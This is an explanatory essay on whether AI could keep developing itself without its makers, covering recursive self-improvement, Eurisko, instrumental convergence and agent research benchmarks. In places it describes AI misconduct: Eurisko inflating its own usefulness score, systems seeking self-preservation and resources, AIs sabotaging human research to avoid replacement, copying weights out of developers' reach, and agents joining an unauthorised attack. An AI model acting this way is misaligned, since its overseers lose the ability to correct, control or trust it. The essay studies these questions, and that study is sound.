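# Could an AI continue its own development after its creators are gone?

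## What the claim says and the terms needed to judge it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps make a more capable AI system, which then does the same. The statistician I. J. Good described a version of it in 1965. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the modern meaning to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who in the 2000s used the phrase only for changes that increase a system's ability to improve, rather than its performance on some task. In the same decade, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber worked out the strictest mathematical version, the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite helps. For a long time, no working system put these ideas into practice. AI companies now use their own models to write code and run experiments for the next model, so what would happen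 to that work if people stopped taking part is now a practical question.

The claim is that a sufficiently capable AI system could keep improving itself and developing the ideas its creators gave it after those creators had stopped working, lost control of it or died. A stronger version adds that the system could decide for itself what to improve next, and so what it would become.

### Following an idea and choosing one

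Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains the difference between the two sentences using its own staff as an example. A new employee gets a specified task, such as repairing an export button. A more experienced employee gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under load, and works out the method alone. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can find its own method for a goal and can match skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that "large performance gaps persist" in choosing goals. Anthropic is describing its own product, so the admission is easier to believe than the praise. The *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a similar picture of the industry, in which people still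 set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Continuing with a supplied idea is easier than choosing a direction. An agent told in January to make a training program faster could still be making it faster in March without ever considering whether speed was worth having. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, split choosing a direction into two jobs. The first is to judge whether a proposed line of research is sound and deserves resources, which researchers can test much as they would test any other kind of grading. The second is to come up with lines of research to propose, and to notice when a question that still scores well is no longer worth answering. They know of no measurement that captures this second job.

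A system's development trajectory is the full sequence of choices that determines what it becomes: research goals, methods, training runs, tests, and the release of a successor. A system that handled all of these except the research goals would confirm the first sentence of the claim but leave the second unresolved.

### How people make a model, and what it could change

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers set the weights through training, in which a computer feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicted what came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The computer repeats this process an enormous number of times. The developer's guide *Understanding AI* compares the weights to knobs that a training loop adjusts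 a little on every pass. Further training on example tasks with correct responses, which a glossary from Harvard's Belfer Center calls instruction tuning, teaches the model to follow instructions.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "AI is grown, more than designed," in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. Neither an engineer nor the model itself can usually add a better skill by editing the file of weights directly. Improving the weights generally takes more training, and training needs compute, or processing power. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, on 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Running a finished model takes far less compute, and anyone with access to the weights can copy them like any other file. A copy could therefore keep working somewhere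 that lacked the compute to train a successor of its own size.

A model by itself answers a prompt and stops. A harness turns it into an agent, which takes an action, reads the result, and chooses its next action in a loop. Chen and colleagues define the harness as everything around the model: its instructions, tools, memory, saved procedures, and the code that decides when to stop. Because a harness is ordinary text and code, an agent with permission to edit files can edit its own harness. The loop also needs an evaluator, which judges the quality of each proposed change and so gives "better" a definite meaning. The evaluator may be a set of software tests, a proof checker, another model, or a person.

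"Improving itself" can then refer to three quite different operations.

An agent can change its tools and notes. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system named after Schmidhuber's idea, keeps an archive of rewritten versions of its own agent code and tests them on programming benchmarks instead of requiring proof that they are improvements. Such changes take few resources and last, but leave the underlying model unchanged. They fail to help surprisingly often. On SkillsBench, a test of saved procedures that Chen and colleagues cite, procedures written by people raised success rates by 16.2 points, while those written by language models brought no measurable gain.

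An AI can retrain its own weights. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind built in 2017. It learned from millions of games against itself, with no data from human games, and within days could beat the earlier versions that had beaten the best human players. Go makes this kind of training unusually easy because the rules determine who won.

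An AI can also build a successor, a new model with its own weights. OpenAI claimed in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex had helped engineer itself. The company's statement, quoted in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), also credits research projects "spanning months or years across all of OpenAI", which people ran and Codex sped up.

The word "self" is loose in this last case, because the successor is a different model. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it only to mean that the process feeds back into itself. The loop also doesn't have to run inside one program. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes it as running through an arrangement of agents, people, automated evaluators and machines, and says that anyone who calls such an arrangement autonomous should specify how much people still do and where.

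### How strict a definition the claim needs

Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ mainly in how much human help they allow. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires that a system take part in modifying itself, retain the modifications, and use the revised system for further improvement. This definition still allows people to do much of the work. AISI applies the term to full automation with no human intervention, and Anthropic to a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a related term, "AI R&D automation", for any use of AI that accelerates AI research and development, such as a chatbot repairing a researcher's script.

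Recursive self-improvement has already begun under the looser definition but not under the strict one. Anthropic writes that its own systems do not meet the strict definition. Some of the public disagreement over whether it has "started" comes from people using different definitions. A claim about an AI whose creators are gone needs the strict definition, because the looser one allows the creators to help.

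An AI can improve itself autonomously without its gains building on each other. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers a usable criterion for when gains do build. Each system must help build a successor that is easier to improve, so that a similar advance takes less effort or the same resources produce a larger one, and this must hold from one generation to the next. A laboratory full of people could meet this criterion, and a fully autonomous system could fail it if each version were slightly better than the last but took more resources to make.

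### Two axes for placing a system

The survey by Chen and colleagues covers 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorts the technical ones along two axes. One axis records what the system improves:

- its behaviour in use, including its harness (393 papers)
- its weights, through a training phase (340)
- its evaluator (318)
- the research process itself (139)

The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. The other axis is who checks the improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal scores the changes while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review.

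When an engineer at an AI company uses a coding assistant such as Claude Code and reads every edit, the assistant contributes to the research process with a human in the loop. AlphaGo Zero improved its own weights, with its games scored by the rules of Go. DeepMind's researchers judged the results, so it had a human on the loop. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes programs, scores them automatically and develops the best ones further, also has a human on the loop, but it improves the research process rather than its own weights. Its discoveries include faster routines for the matrix arithmetic that AI models depend on and better scheduling in Google's data centres.

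Nearly all of the surveyed work has a human on the loop, and little of it is closed-loop. The survey lists several weaknesses in its sample: its searches favoured recent and active topics, a single annotator classified the work, and companies publish only part of what they do. Closed loops may therefore be more common inside companies than in the literature.

Another gap in the grid matters more for the claim. Both axes take the system's objective as given, so a system in the closed-loop row may still be pursuing an objective that a person set. A closed-loop result is evidence that people no longer check the system's work, but they may still choose what it works toward. Anyone who cites such a result for the stronger version of the claim therefore needs a further argument.

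### Four ways for people to be absent

"Gone" covers four situations, and evidence from one of them often fails to carry over to the next.

**Unattended** means that nobody is watching. In A-Evolve-Training, an experiment that Chen and colleagues single out, an AI system ran the later stages of training for a language model with 30 billion weights. It proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched runs, read the results and decided what to keep, through four rounds over several weeks with no human in the loop. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87, and placed eighth of roughly 4,000. Although the system ran unattended, people had set its objective and the range of things it could try.

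**Abandoned** means that the makers have left the project or dissolved, while the system keeps some of its access. Companies already have small-scale versions of this. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports an analysis by Arrakis Security of thousands of agents in customers' systems. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days and 44% had not run in 180, yet they retained credentials and connections. "In most companies nobody owns it," the firm's chief executive said of an agent that has fallen out of use. Arrakis works in security and has a reason to find exposure, and some agents that look dormant run only once a quarter. An idle agent with valid passwords is also doing no work. The figures support the idea that agents keep their access after people stop paying attention to them, which is only part of what abandonment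 would require. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* (2026) warns of a slightly closer case, in which a retired agent leaves behind a job scheduled for next week or an unfinished task that it has passed to another agent.

**Shut out** means that the makers exist and want to intervene but cannot reach the system. An example would be a model that had copied its weights to rented servers under an account its developer did not know about. AISI tests models for the skills this would take. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives success rates on self-replication tests of 5% in 2023 and 60% in 2025, with no evidence so far of models spontaneously attempting to self-replicate. An incident in 2026 was a borderline case. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to work in isolation, had communicated through an unauthorised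 message board, and that roughly 700 of them later joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had lost track of what its agents were doing but moved to contain them once it knew, so the incident is closer to "unattended" than to "shut out".

**Extinct** means that no people are alive. There is no example to study, so we have to imagine a data centre the morning after extinction, with agents partway through a training run and nobody to replace a failed drive or keep the power stations supplied. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, calls AI systems that could keep going from there "self-sufficient". In the other three cases, a system can rely on electricity, chips and repairs that people provide, knowingly or otherwise. The weeks of unattended training in A-Evolve-Training therefore provide very little evidence about the extinct case.

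For the claim to hold in any of the four cases, the system needs a reason to continue, the ability to do the research, a way to stay productive without correction, power, and working machines. Improvement could continue without compounding gains, but each step would be harder than the last. The columns below, read from left to right, give a workable order for testing the claim.

| Case | A reason to continue | Research ability | Staying productive | Compounding gains | Power and hardware |
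|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended | An instruction still in force | Enough for the assigned task; people choose the next one | Until someone next looks, perhaps weeks | Useful, but the run can go on without them | The makers pay the bills and repair the machines |
| Abandoned | A standing goal or schedule that nobody cancelled | Enough to pick the next task as well as do it | Months or years, with nobody to restart a stalled run | Needed if progress is not to fade | Accounts that stay paid and keys that stay valid; strangers run the data centre |
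| Shut out | A goal that holds up against the makers' wish to stop | The same, possibly without the makers' data and code | Indefinitely, while people try to interfere | Needed to keep pace with the makers' newer systems | Compute that the system buys or takes from people |
| Extinct | A goal that needs no living person to request or approve the work | All of AI research, plus the engineering that keeps machines running | Indefinitely, with no outside correction at all | Needed if existing hardware would otherwise wear out before the system learns to replace it | Everything: generation, mining, chip-making, transport and repair |

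## Why an AI might carry on with work nobody is asking for

A system will carry on without its makers only if several things are true at once. Set out as premises, the argument that it would do so runs as follows:

1. The idea that people gave the system leaves a next step to take.
2. The system can tell whether a step was an improvement without asking anyone.
3. It keeps what it has gained and can resume from there after an interruption.
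4. It has the means to act, including skill, access, compute and electricity.
5. It has a reason to continue.

If all five are true, the work continues after people stop working on it. That would establish only the modest version of the claim, since the system would still be developing an idea that people supplied.

A different requirement for continued development matters most in each of the four kinds of absence. An unattended system is weakest at judging its progress, and could spend a weekend raising a score that no longer measures anything before anyone notices. An abandoned system will probably run out of next steps. If the makers are shut out, the outcome depends most on the system's reason to continue. After human extinction, the system's means of continuing would fail first.

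### Good's machine and the people who ask it for another

The best-known version of the argument comes from Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

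Good's definition includes much of what he needs to prove. A machine that beats people at every intellectual activity can judge its own progress and choose its own research goals, because those are intellectual activities too. Anyone applying the argument to a real system has to show that it has these abilities. Good also moves from what the machine could do to what would "unquestionably" happen, without giving a reason why it would start designing better machines. He leaves out the factories and materials a new machine would need, and he assumes that each improvement makes another one feasible.

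In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good thought the reason would come from people. He imagined them educating the machine, teaching it how it was built, and then asking it to design a larger and more economical one. In a note to the essay, he also asked when a machine should reinforce its own behaviour without a trainer to reward it. For a machine that sorts objects into groups, he suggested checking whether the objects in each group also resembled one another in ways the machine had not used to sort them. This early proposal would let a machine judge its progress at sorting without asking anyone, but it would not give a machine a way to decide which research was worth doing.

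In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the writer Vernor Vinge agreed that Good had captured the essence of a runaway process, but thought Good had not taken the idea far enough. Vinge argued that a machine of this kind would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. If Vinge is right, people can't rely on being able to start or stop the process by asking.

### Eurisko, a program that rewrote its own rules

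Around 1980, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, built a program that did, on a small scale, some of what the claim describes. His earlier program, AM, had looked for new mathematical concepts by changing short pieces of code. It eventually failed because it could not discover new heuristics, or rules of thumb, to guide it in the fields it opened up. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes the successor he wrote to find new heuristics.

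Eurisko stored its heuristics in the same format as everything else it worked on, such as numbers and warships, so a heuristic for modifying concepts could also modify other heuristics. Lenat's first attempts at this went badly because many heuristics contained more than a page of code, and most changes to a page of code break it. He then split the heuristics into small labelled parts, which cut the average piece from 60 lines to 3, and useful variants began to appear.

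In one episode, Eurisko followed a rule that recommended generalising anything that had often succeeded, and tried to generalise another of its successful rules. It loosened the test for when that rule might be relevant by changing an "and" to an "or". The new version came up for consideration much more often but proved relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would each have prevented the mistake. It followed these only some of the time, recorded how they performed, and permanently adopted one that forbade replacing "and" with "or" in a rule's conditions, along with a variant of another.

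Eurisko's best-known success came in a war game, the Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players spend an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko altered the designs, simulated battles between them, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. One rule was to choose values that were nearly extreme. The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, and it won the 1981 national tournament although nobody connected with the program had ever played. After the organisers changed the rules, Eurisko reused its more general heuristics to design a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships, and won again in 1982.

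Lenat openly said that the program had mainly found loopholes. For example, under the game's rules, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

Eurisko spent about 1,300 hours of computer time on the fleets, and the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* reports about 10,000 simulated battles. Each morning, Lenat went through the overnight results, removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He credited himself with roughly 60% of the win and Eurisko with 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. He said Eurisko had produced all the innovative designs, while he had caught errors that the program would have taken far longer to correct.

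*Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS Win*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the more sceptical view that Lenat was promoting his software, so giving Eurisko even 40% of the credit was probably generous. On this view, Eurisko may have been a tool for running simulations too tedious to do by hand. The exact split matters less here than the daily pruning, because it means Eurisko's victories are evidence about a program that worked unattended for a night at a time.

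The program's own judgement could go badly wrong. One of its first new heuristics quickly rose almost to the maximum score for usefulness, which excited Lenat until he found that it was adding its own name to the discoverers of any valuable conjecture. Eurisko's rules could edit the code that scored them, so he had to set aside a small section of code that the program could not change. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes a recent technical paper as saying that every self-improvement loop rests on a claim that some signal can take the place of human judgement. In Eurisko that signal was the usefulness score, which failed as soon as a heuristic could raise its own score by taking credit for other rules' discoveries.

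Eurisko could also run out of next steps. In one run it made the fleet game a separate topic, exhausted its ideas for it, and days later merged it back into games in general. In about 500 hours on mathematics, it produced 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suspected that people had already explored those fields too thoroughly, or that he had organised the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly. Whenever Eurisko tried to rewrite the code that controlled its overall operation, it introduced bugs.

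Eurisko always had more work to do, even without requests from users. It chose a topic, then a task, then a rule to apply, reviewed what had happened and started again. A failed task usually went back on its task list, often with new tasks that might help it succeed the next time. Users could submit requests, which got a high priority.

### Instructions that nobody cancels and goals that favour improvement

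Eurisko did not need ambition to keep working. A thermostat keeps heating an empty house because nobody has turned it off, and an agent told to make a program faster can keep working for the same reason, even if its makers have lost interest or died. The instruction still applies in their absence unless it sets an end date or requires someone's approval.

Whether an agent carries on then depends heavily on how its instruction is worded. An agent told to bring an error rate below 2% has finished when it gets there, while one told to keep reducing the error rate has no stopping point. Even a standing instruction could keep an agent improving a training program for years without giving it any reason to improve itself, unless self-improvement was the assignment or seemed useful for completing it.

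Greater capability helps with almost any goal, so a system that pursues a goal has a reason to become more capable even if nobody has told it to. An improvement can help with every later task. Philosophers call this kind of reason instrumental, because improvement is a means to the system's goal.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that goal-seeking systems would look for more efficient algorithms and better ways to learn. He doubted that people could prevent this by locking up the hardware or hiding the system's code, since a capable system would treat such barriers as problems to solve. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), he called self-improvement "in some sense a force of nature" and mentioned the $8 billion that people spend on improving themselves, though such spending is poor evidence of how software would behave.

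The philosopher Nick Bostrom independently reached a similar conclusion. According to the Alignment Forum's summary of the two arguments, self-improving systems with very different final goals would probably come to share a set of instrumental values. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. The values usually listed include self-preservation and acquiring resources, which would help a system whether its goal was to make paper clips or cure a disease.

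Not every goal gives an AI a reason to improve itself or gather resources. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, or to be as unintelligent as possible. More ordinarily, a short deadline can remove the reason. An agent that has to deliver a report by Friday would be unwise to spend Wednesday and Thursday redesigning itself. The instrumental argument applies best to systems that have open-ended goals and choose their actions by looking far ahead. It is reasoned from first principles, with no experiment behind it. The argument matters most when the makers are shut out, because a goal can give a system a reason to resist the people who want it to stop. It isn't needed to explain why an abandoned agent is still running, since a forgotten instruction is enough.

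### Salib's case for an AI that holds back

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, accepts most of the instrumental argument and draws the opposite conclusion. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, starts from the standard reasons for people to fear an AI more capable than themselves. A very capable system can have any goal at all. Most goals make it useful to seize resources and avoid being switched off. And nobody knows how to ensure that such a system shares its maker's goals, which is the alignment problem. An AI about to create a more capable AI, Salib argues, faces the same danger. (He uses words such as "fear" and "want" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act.)

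He tests this on a machine that makes paper clips. If it builds a more powerful machine to collect steel, the new machine may start dismantling the hardware that the first one runs on. If the first machine instead gives the new one its own goal, which is to maximise the number of clips it makes itself, the new machine becomes a stronger competitor for the same metal.

Retraining its own weights may look safer to an AI, since there is no second machine to compete with. But training does not reliably produce the goal that the trainer rewards. A system rewarded for making paper clips might come to value bending metal. After retraining, it might instead value casting clips in moulds, which yields more clips but would be a disaster by the standards of the original system. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. In training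 there were always more chests than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected them all before opening the last chest. An AI also could not simply transfer its learned goals to a successor, because they are spread across billions of weights in a form that nobody can yet read.

An AI could copy itself exactly without retraining. But if its goal refers to itself, each copy becomes a rival, and large groups often behave in ways that none of their members intended. Salib considers better hardware a relatively safe option, but an AI might need to build a chip factory to get it, which people would probably notice. Running much faster could also change the AI's priorities.

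All this restrains an AI only if it recognises the danger before it acts. Salib therefore considers all six orders in which an AI could gain three abilities. He concludes that it will most probably become able to recognise the risk first, then to improve itself, and last to align the improved version. An AI must already understand that it has goals, and that a better system might have different ones, before it can deliberately improve itself. Aligning the result is harder, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build a capable one that shares its maker's goals. People have followed the same order, since most can understand the argument about AI risk, a few can advance AI research, and none has solved alignment.

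Salib predicts that progress will level off when AIs reach roughly human ability, at least if the AIs have any say. Progress has not leveled off since he wrote, but people still direct the research, so the prediction remains untested.

He also considers whether competition would push AIs into improving themselves against their better judgement, as it seems to push companies. AIs might cooperate more easily than people do, because they could show one another their code or predict what an exact copy would do, and because there would be very few of them at first. They might also slow down human researchers by corrupting data and adding bugs, since a newer model would threaten to replace them.

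Good noticed part of this problem in 1962, when he wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to design a much better one to replace it. He proposed letting the machine improve itself, for example by becoming larger. Salib's metal-bender shows why that may not be enough, because a machine can retrain itself into something that no longer has its original goal, even without building a separate successor.

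### What could still make an AI go ahead

Salib's examples do not include changes to the harness, the software around the model. Omohundro described a similar kind of change in the same Self-Aware Systems talk. If engineers made a system feel nauseous whenever it thought about changing its source code, he said, it might build another layer on top and change that instead. An agent that edits only its harness, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, also keeps whatever goals training put into the weights. The harness does contain the agent's instructions and memory, so a careless edit could lead it to pursue a different goal. But an agent can read those files, compare versions and restore the old one, which makes editing them much less risky than retraining. The gains are probably smaller too, because a better harness still depends on the same model. Salib's objection is therefore weak for an agent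 that improves its tools, and much stronger for one that trains a successor.

An agent following instructions may never consider whether its successor would share its goals. Salib concedes that people could use narrow systems, with no awareness of their own goals, to improve AI. He calls this a serious danger but leaves it outside his argument, which concerns systems that act rationally on goals of their own. That is a large exclusion for the claim about absent creators. OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.3-Codex helped engineer itself describes a model doing assigned work, and an unattended or abandoned agent could do the same kind of work.

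Even an agent that did ask might see no reason to stop. Salib's paper-clip machine has a reason, because its successor might neglect bending paper clips, but an agent whose only goal is to raise the next model's test scores would lose nothing if that model cared about something else.

An AI might also solve the alignment problem. Salib expects a capable AI to pause its own development until it does, and he says the pause could last indefinitely. He finds this reassuring because people would be working on the same problem and would have a fair chance of solving it first. If people are gone, that reassurance no longer holds, because nobody else is working on the problem and the AI can wait for as long as its machines keep running.

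An AI might not wait for a complete solution either. Salib's reasoning implies that an AI should be cautious, and Omohundro had already said that systems would take "great care in modifying themselves", but he also expected them to work hard for any change they felt confident about. How much confidence is enough depends on what the AI stands to gain, and people facing the same choice have gone ahead without certainty. An AI could begin with small changes it could test and reverse. With enough assurance, it might even accept replacement. The LessWrong Wiki gives the example of a weaker AI that destroys itself to make way for a stronger one with the same goals.

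Rivals could force an AI to improve itself. Salib admits that an agreement among a few AIs not to do so might collapse as people built more of them. The pressure would be greatest on an AI that had shut out its makers, because they would still be developing newer models, and it would fall behind those models if it refused to improve. After human extinction, there might be no rivals. A single surviving AI could then take its time deciding whether to risk changing its own goals, limited only by the wear on its hardware. If it chose not to improve, it would have to keep that hardware running with the abilities it already had.

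## Testing whether a system can do AI research without people

Even an AI with good reason to continue its own development would have to do the research, which consists of many different jobs. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by three researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, lists more than sixty tasks that people do at leading AI companies. The researchers modelled their list on O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations down into tasks. They needed a new list because O\*NET's entries for computer scientists were too vague to show what AI had taken over.

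### The six phases and what a pass would look like

Epoch sorts the tasks into six phases. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how the company's researchers use AI agents, names them Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Epoch asked AI researchers about their jobs in 2024. Their answers also fell into six areas, but none was devoted to deciding what to work on.

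Suppose a developer leaves behind a system with one instruction, to make its model better at writing mathematical proofs. The table describes how the system would have to perform in each phase without help.

| Phase | Work it covers | A pass without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | The system sees that its work on proofs has stopped paying off, ends it, and picks a better question |
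| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | It plans an experiment that could prove its idea wrong, with enough data to detect a real effect |
| Build | Code and datasets | It writes working training code and gathers data that resembles real use |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users | It notices overnight that a training run has gone wrong, finds the cause and restores the run |
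| Analyze | Experiments, models, other people's research | It can tell an improvement from luck or a bug, and claims no more than the data support |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | A fresh copy of the system can take over the work from its notes |

People might not be able to read those notes, but after human extinction that wouldn't matter. Epoch similarly says that AI systems may never need to write a summary memo, one of the tasks on its list, if they have other ways of informing one another. It also warns that future systems might make progress in ways unlike human research, which a list of human tasks wouldn't cover.

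Epoch rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far AI has automated it, and calls these ratings quite subjective. At level 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person drives the work and reviews everything. At level 3, it does large pieces under close direction. At level 4, which Epoch calls "leads", it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. At level 5, it does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. A system whose makers were gone would need to be at level 5, or close to it, in every phase it could not skip.

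### Research with an automatic score

Researchers usually test these abilities with tasks that a program can score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists many examples. RE-Bench has seven machine-learning engineering problems and compares agents with human experts under time limits. MLE-Bench ranks agents against the human entrants in 75 data-science competitions. In CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Such tests are objective, cheap and easy to repeat, and agents have improved at them quickly. Anthropic reports that success rates on CORE-Bench rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later.

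Agents have also beaten people on scored problems that are closer to real research. One is weak-to-strong supervision, which means getting good results from a strong model when only a weaker model is available to teach it. This matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The usual measure is the share of the performance gap between the two models that training recovers. If the weak model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the strong model would answer 80% after training on correct answers, recovering half the gap means reaching 70%.

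Anthropic gave this problem to nine agents. They recovered 97% of the gap in about 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Two people who worked on it for a week recovered 23%. In the example above, the agents would have reached just over 79% and the people just under 65%.

The agents had more time than the people: ten times as many hours in total, if each person worked 40 hours. But an agent's hour cost only about $22, and a company can buy thousands of those hours more easily than it can hire researchers. The figures come from Anthropic, which was testing its own product.

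Before the agents began, people had chosen the problem and the measure of success, which was the performance of the trained model. After each experiment, an agent could find out whether its idea had helped. It never had to decide whether the problem was worth 800 hours, or whether a higher score would still mean better supervision. The study is therefore good evidence that agents can work unattended on a scored problem, but it leaves most of the Decide phase untested.

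Any test that is scored automatically has this blind spot. Someone has to reduce success to a number before the test starts, and in open-ended research, working out what counts as success is often the hard part.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

Without an automatic score, someone has to judge the answers. Some developers have sent AI-written papers to academic conferences, where the reviewers don't know who wrote them. The AI Scientist-v2, a system built by the company Sakana, produced three papers for a workshop at a 2025 AI conference. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand.

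Acceptance by a conference is weak evidence of research ability. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has run two experiments in which two committees separately reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that were accepted.

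Kirgis and colleagues wanted graders who knew the subject thoroughly, so they recruited researchers who had written two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet public. They gave each paper's central question to an AI agent and asked these researchers to grade the result as they would a conference submission, a method they call shadow evaluation. The agents could not look up the answers or remember them from training, because the papers were unpublished.

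One question was how well people can control personas, the characters that a language model can adopt. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. The original authors worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets.

Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in an open-source harness called OpenClaw. It had a Linux computer, the open web, rented graphics chips, $3,000 of model credits and six days, including a one-day extension. It could delegate work to subagents and check its remaining time and money at any time. It could also have its drafts reviewed by outside AI tools and by a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form.

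The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing during the detector project, the agent traced the problem to a missing system folder and fixed it. Before the runs, the team had asked twelve collaborators what they expected, and nine of the eleven who answered this question predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Both graders were impressed by the engineering and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

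The research itself went wrong within hours. The personas agent had set aside about 42 hours for exploring different approaches but settled on one after five hours. The detector agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, after tests too small to show whether they worked. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within about ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction again, although more than four days remained. After failing to build a detector, the detector agent wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called the inference "a huge leap".

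The reviewing subagent never recommended accepting a draft, and it found many of the faults that the human graders later found, including hand-picked data. The agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, said that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one." One outside AI review tool was more lenient than the other AI reviewers, and both agents gave its praise too much weight.

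Each agent used less than half of its model credits. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again.

The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the detector paper scored 1. Both also exceeded the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without a full review. The agents produced a few minor findings that interested the graders. For instance, other researchers had found that training a model on harmful answers in one narrow area can make it misbehave much more widely, and the personas agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

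People supplied the questions, the budgets, the accounts and the review form. During the runs they patched a bug in OpenClaw, extended the deadline by a day, and asked for a rewrite because the first versions were hard to read. Nobody suggested a research idea or told an agent it was on the wrong track. The runs are therefore a fair test of whether an unattended system can research a question it has been given.

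### How much weight two rejections can bear

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and each had already answered the same question in their own way, which could have made them harsher on a different approach. The researchers also disclose that the study's core team is known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. They published the reviews and most of the logs so that others could check their interpretation.

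The harness, rather than the model, may have caused some of the failures. The OpenClaw bug forced the detector agent to restart its session 14 times and the personas agent five times, and with each restart the agent lost some of what it had been keeping track of. To check, the team repeated the detector project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. This agent found a dataset with real changes, whereas the earlier one had relied mainly on artificial changes, but it otherwise failed in much the same ways. It also mismanaged its budget in the opposite direction, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

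More time would probably not have fixed the papers, because the agents had time left and the graders objected mainly to the agents' choices. Extended reasoning did help. In earlier trials with it switched off, the same model skimmed the literature and wrote so badly that the team did not ask the authors to grade the results. A more capable model might do better still. The team could not test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company deliberately limits what the model will do in frontier AI research.

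The researchers did use Fable 5 for another job, which amounted to a small test of self-improvement. After the trial runs, they gave it the logs and a description of what had gone wrong, and asked it to improve the harness. Fable 5 made some of the same mistakes as the agents doing the research. It made sweeping changes based on single examples and swapped rules in and out, but none of this seemed to fix the underlying problems.

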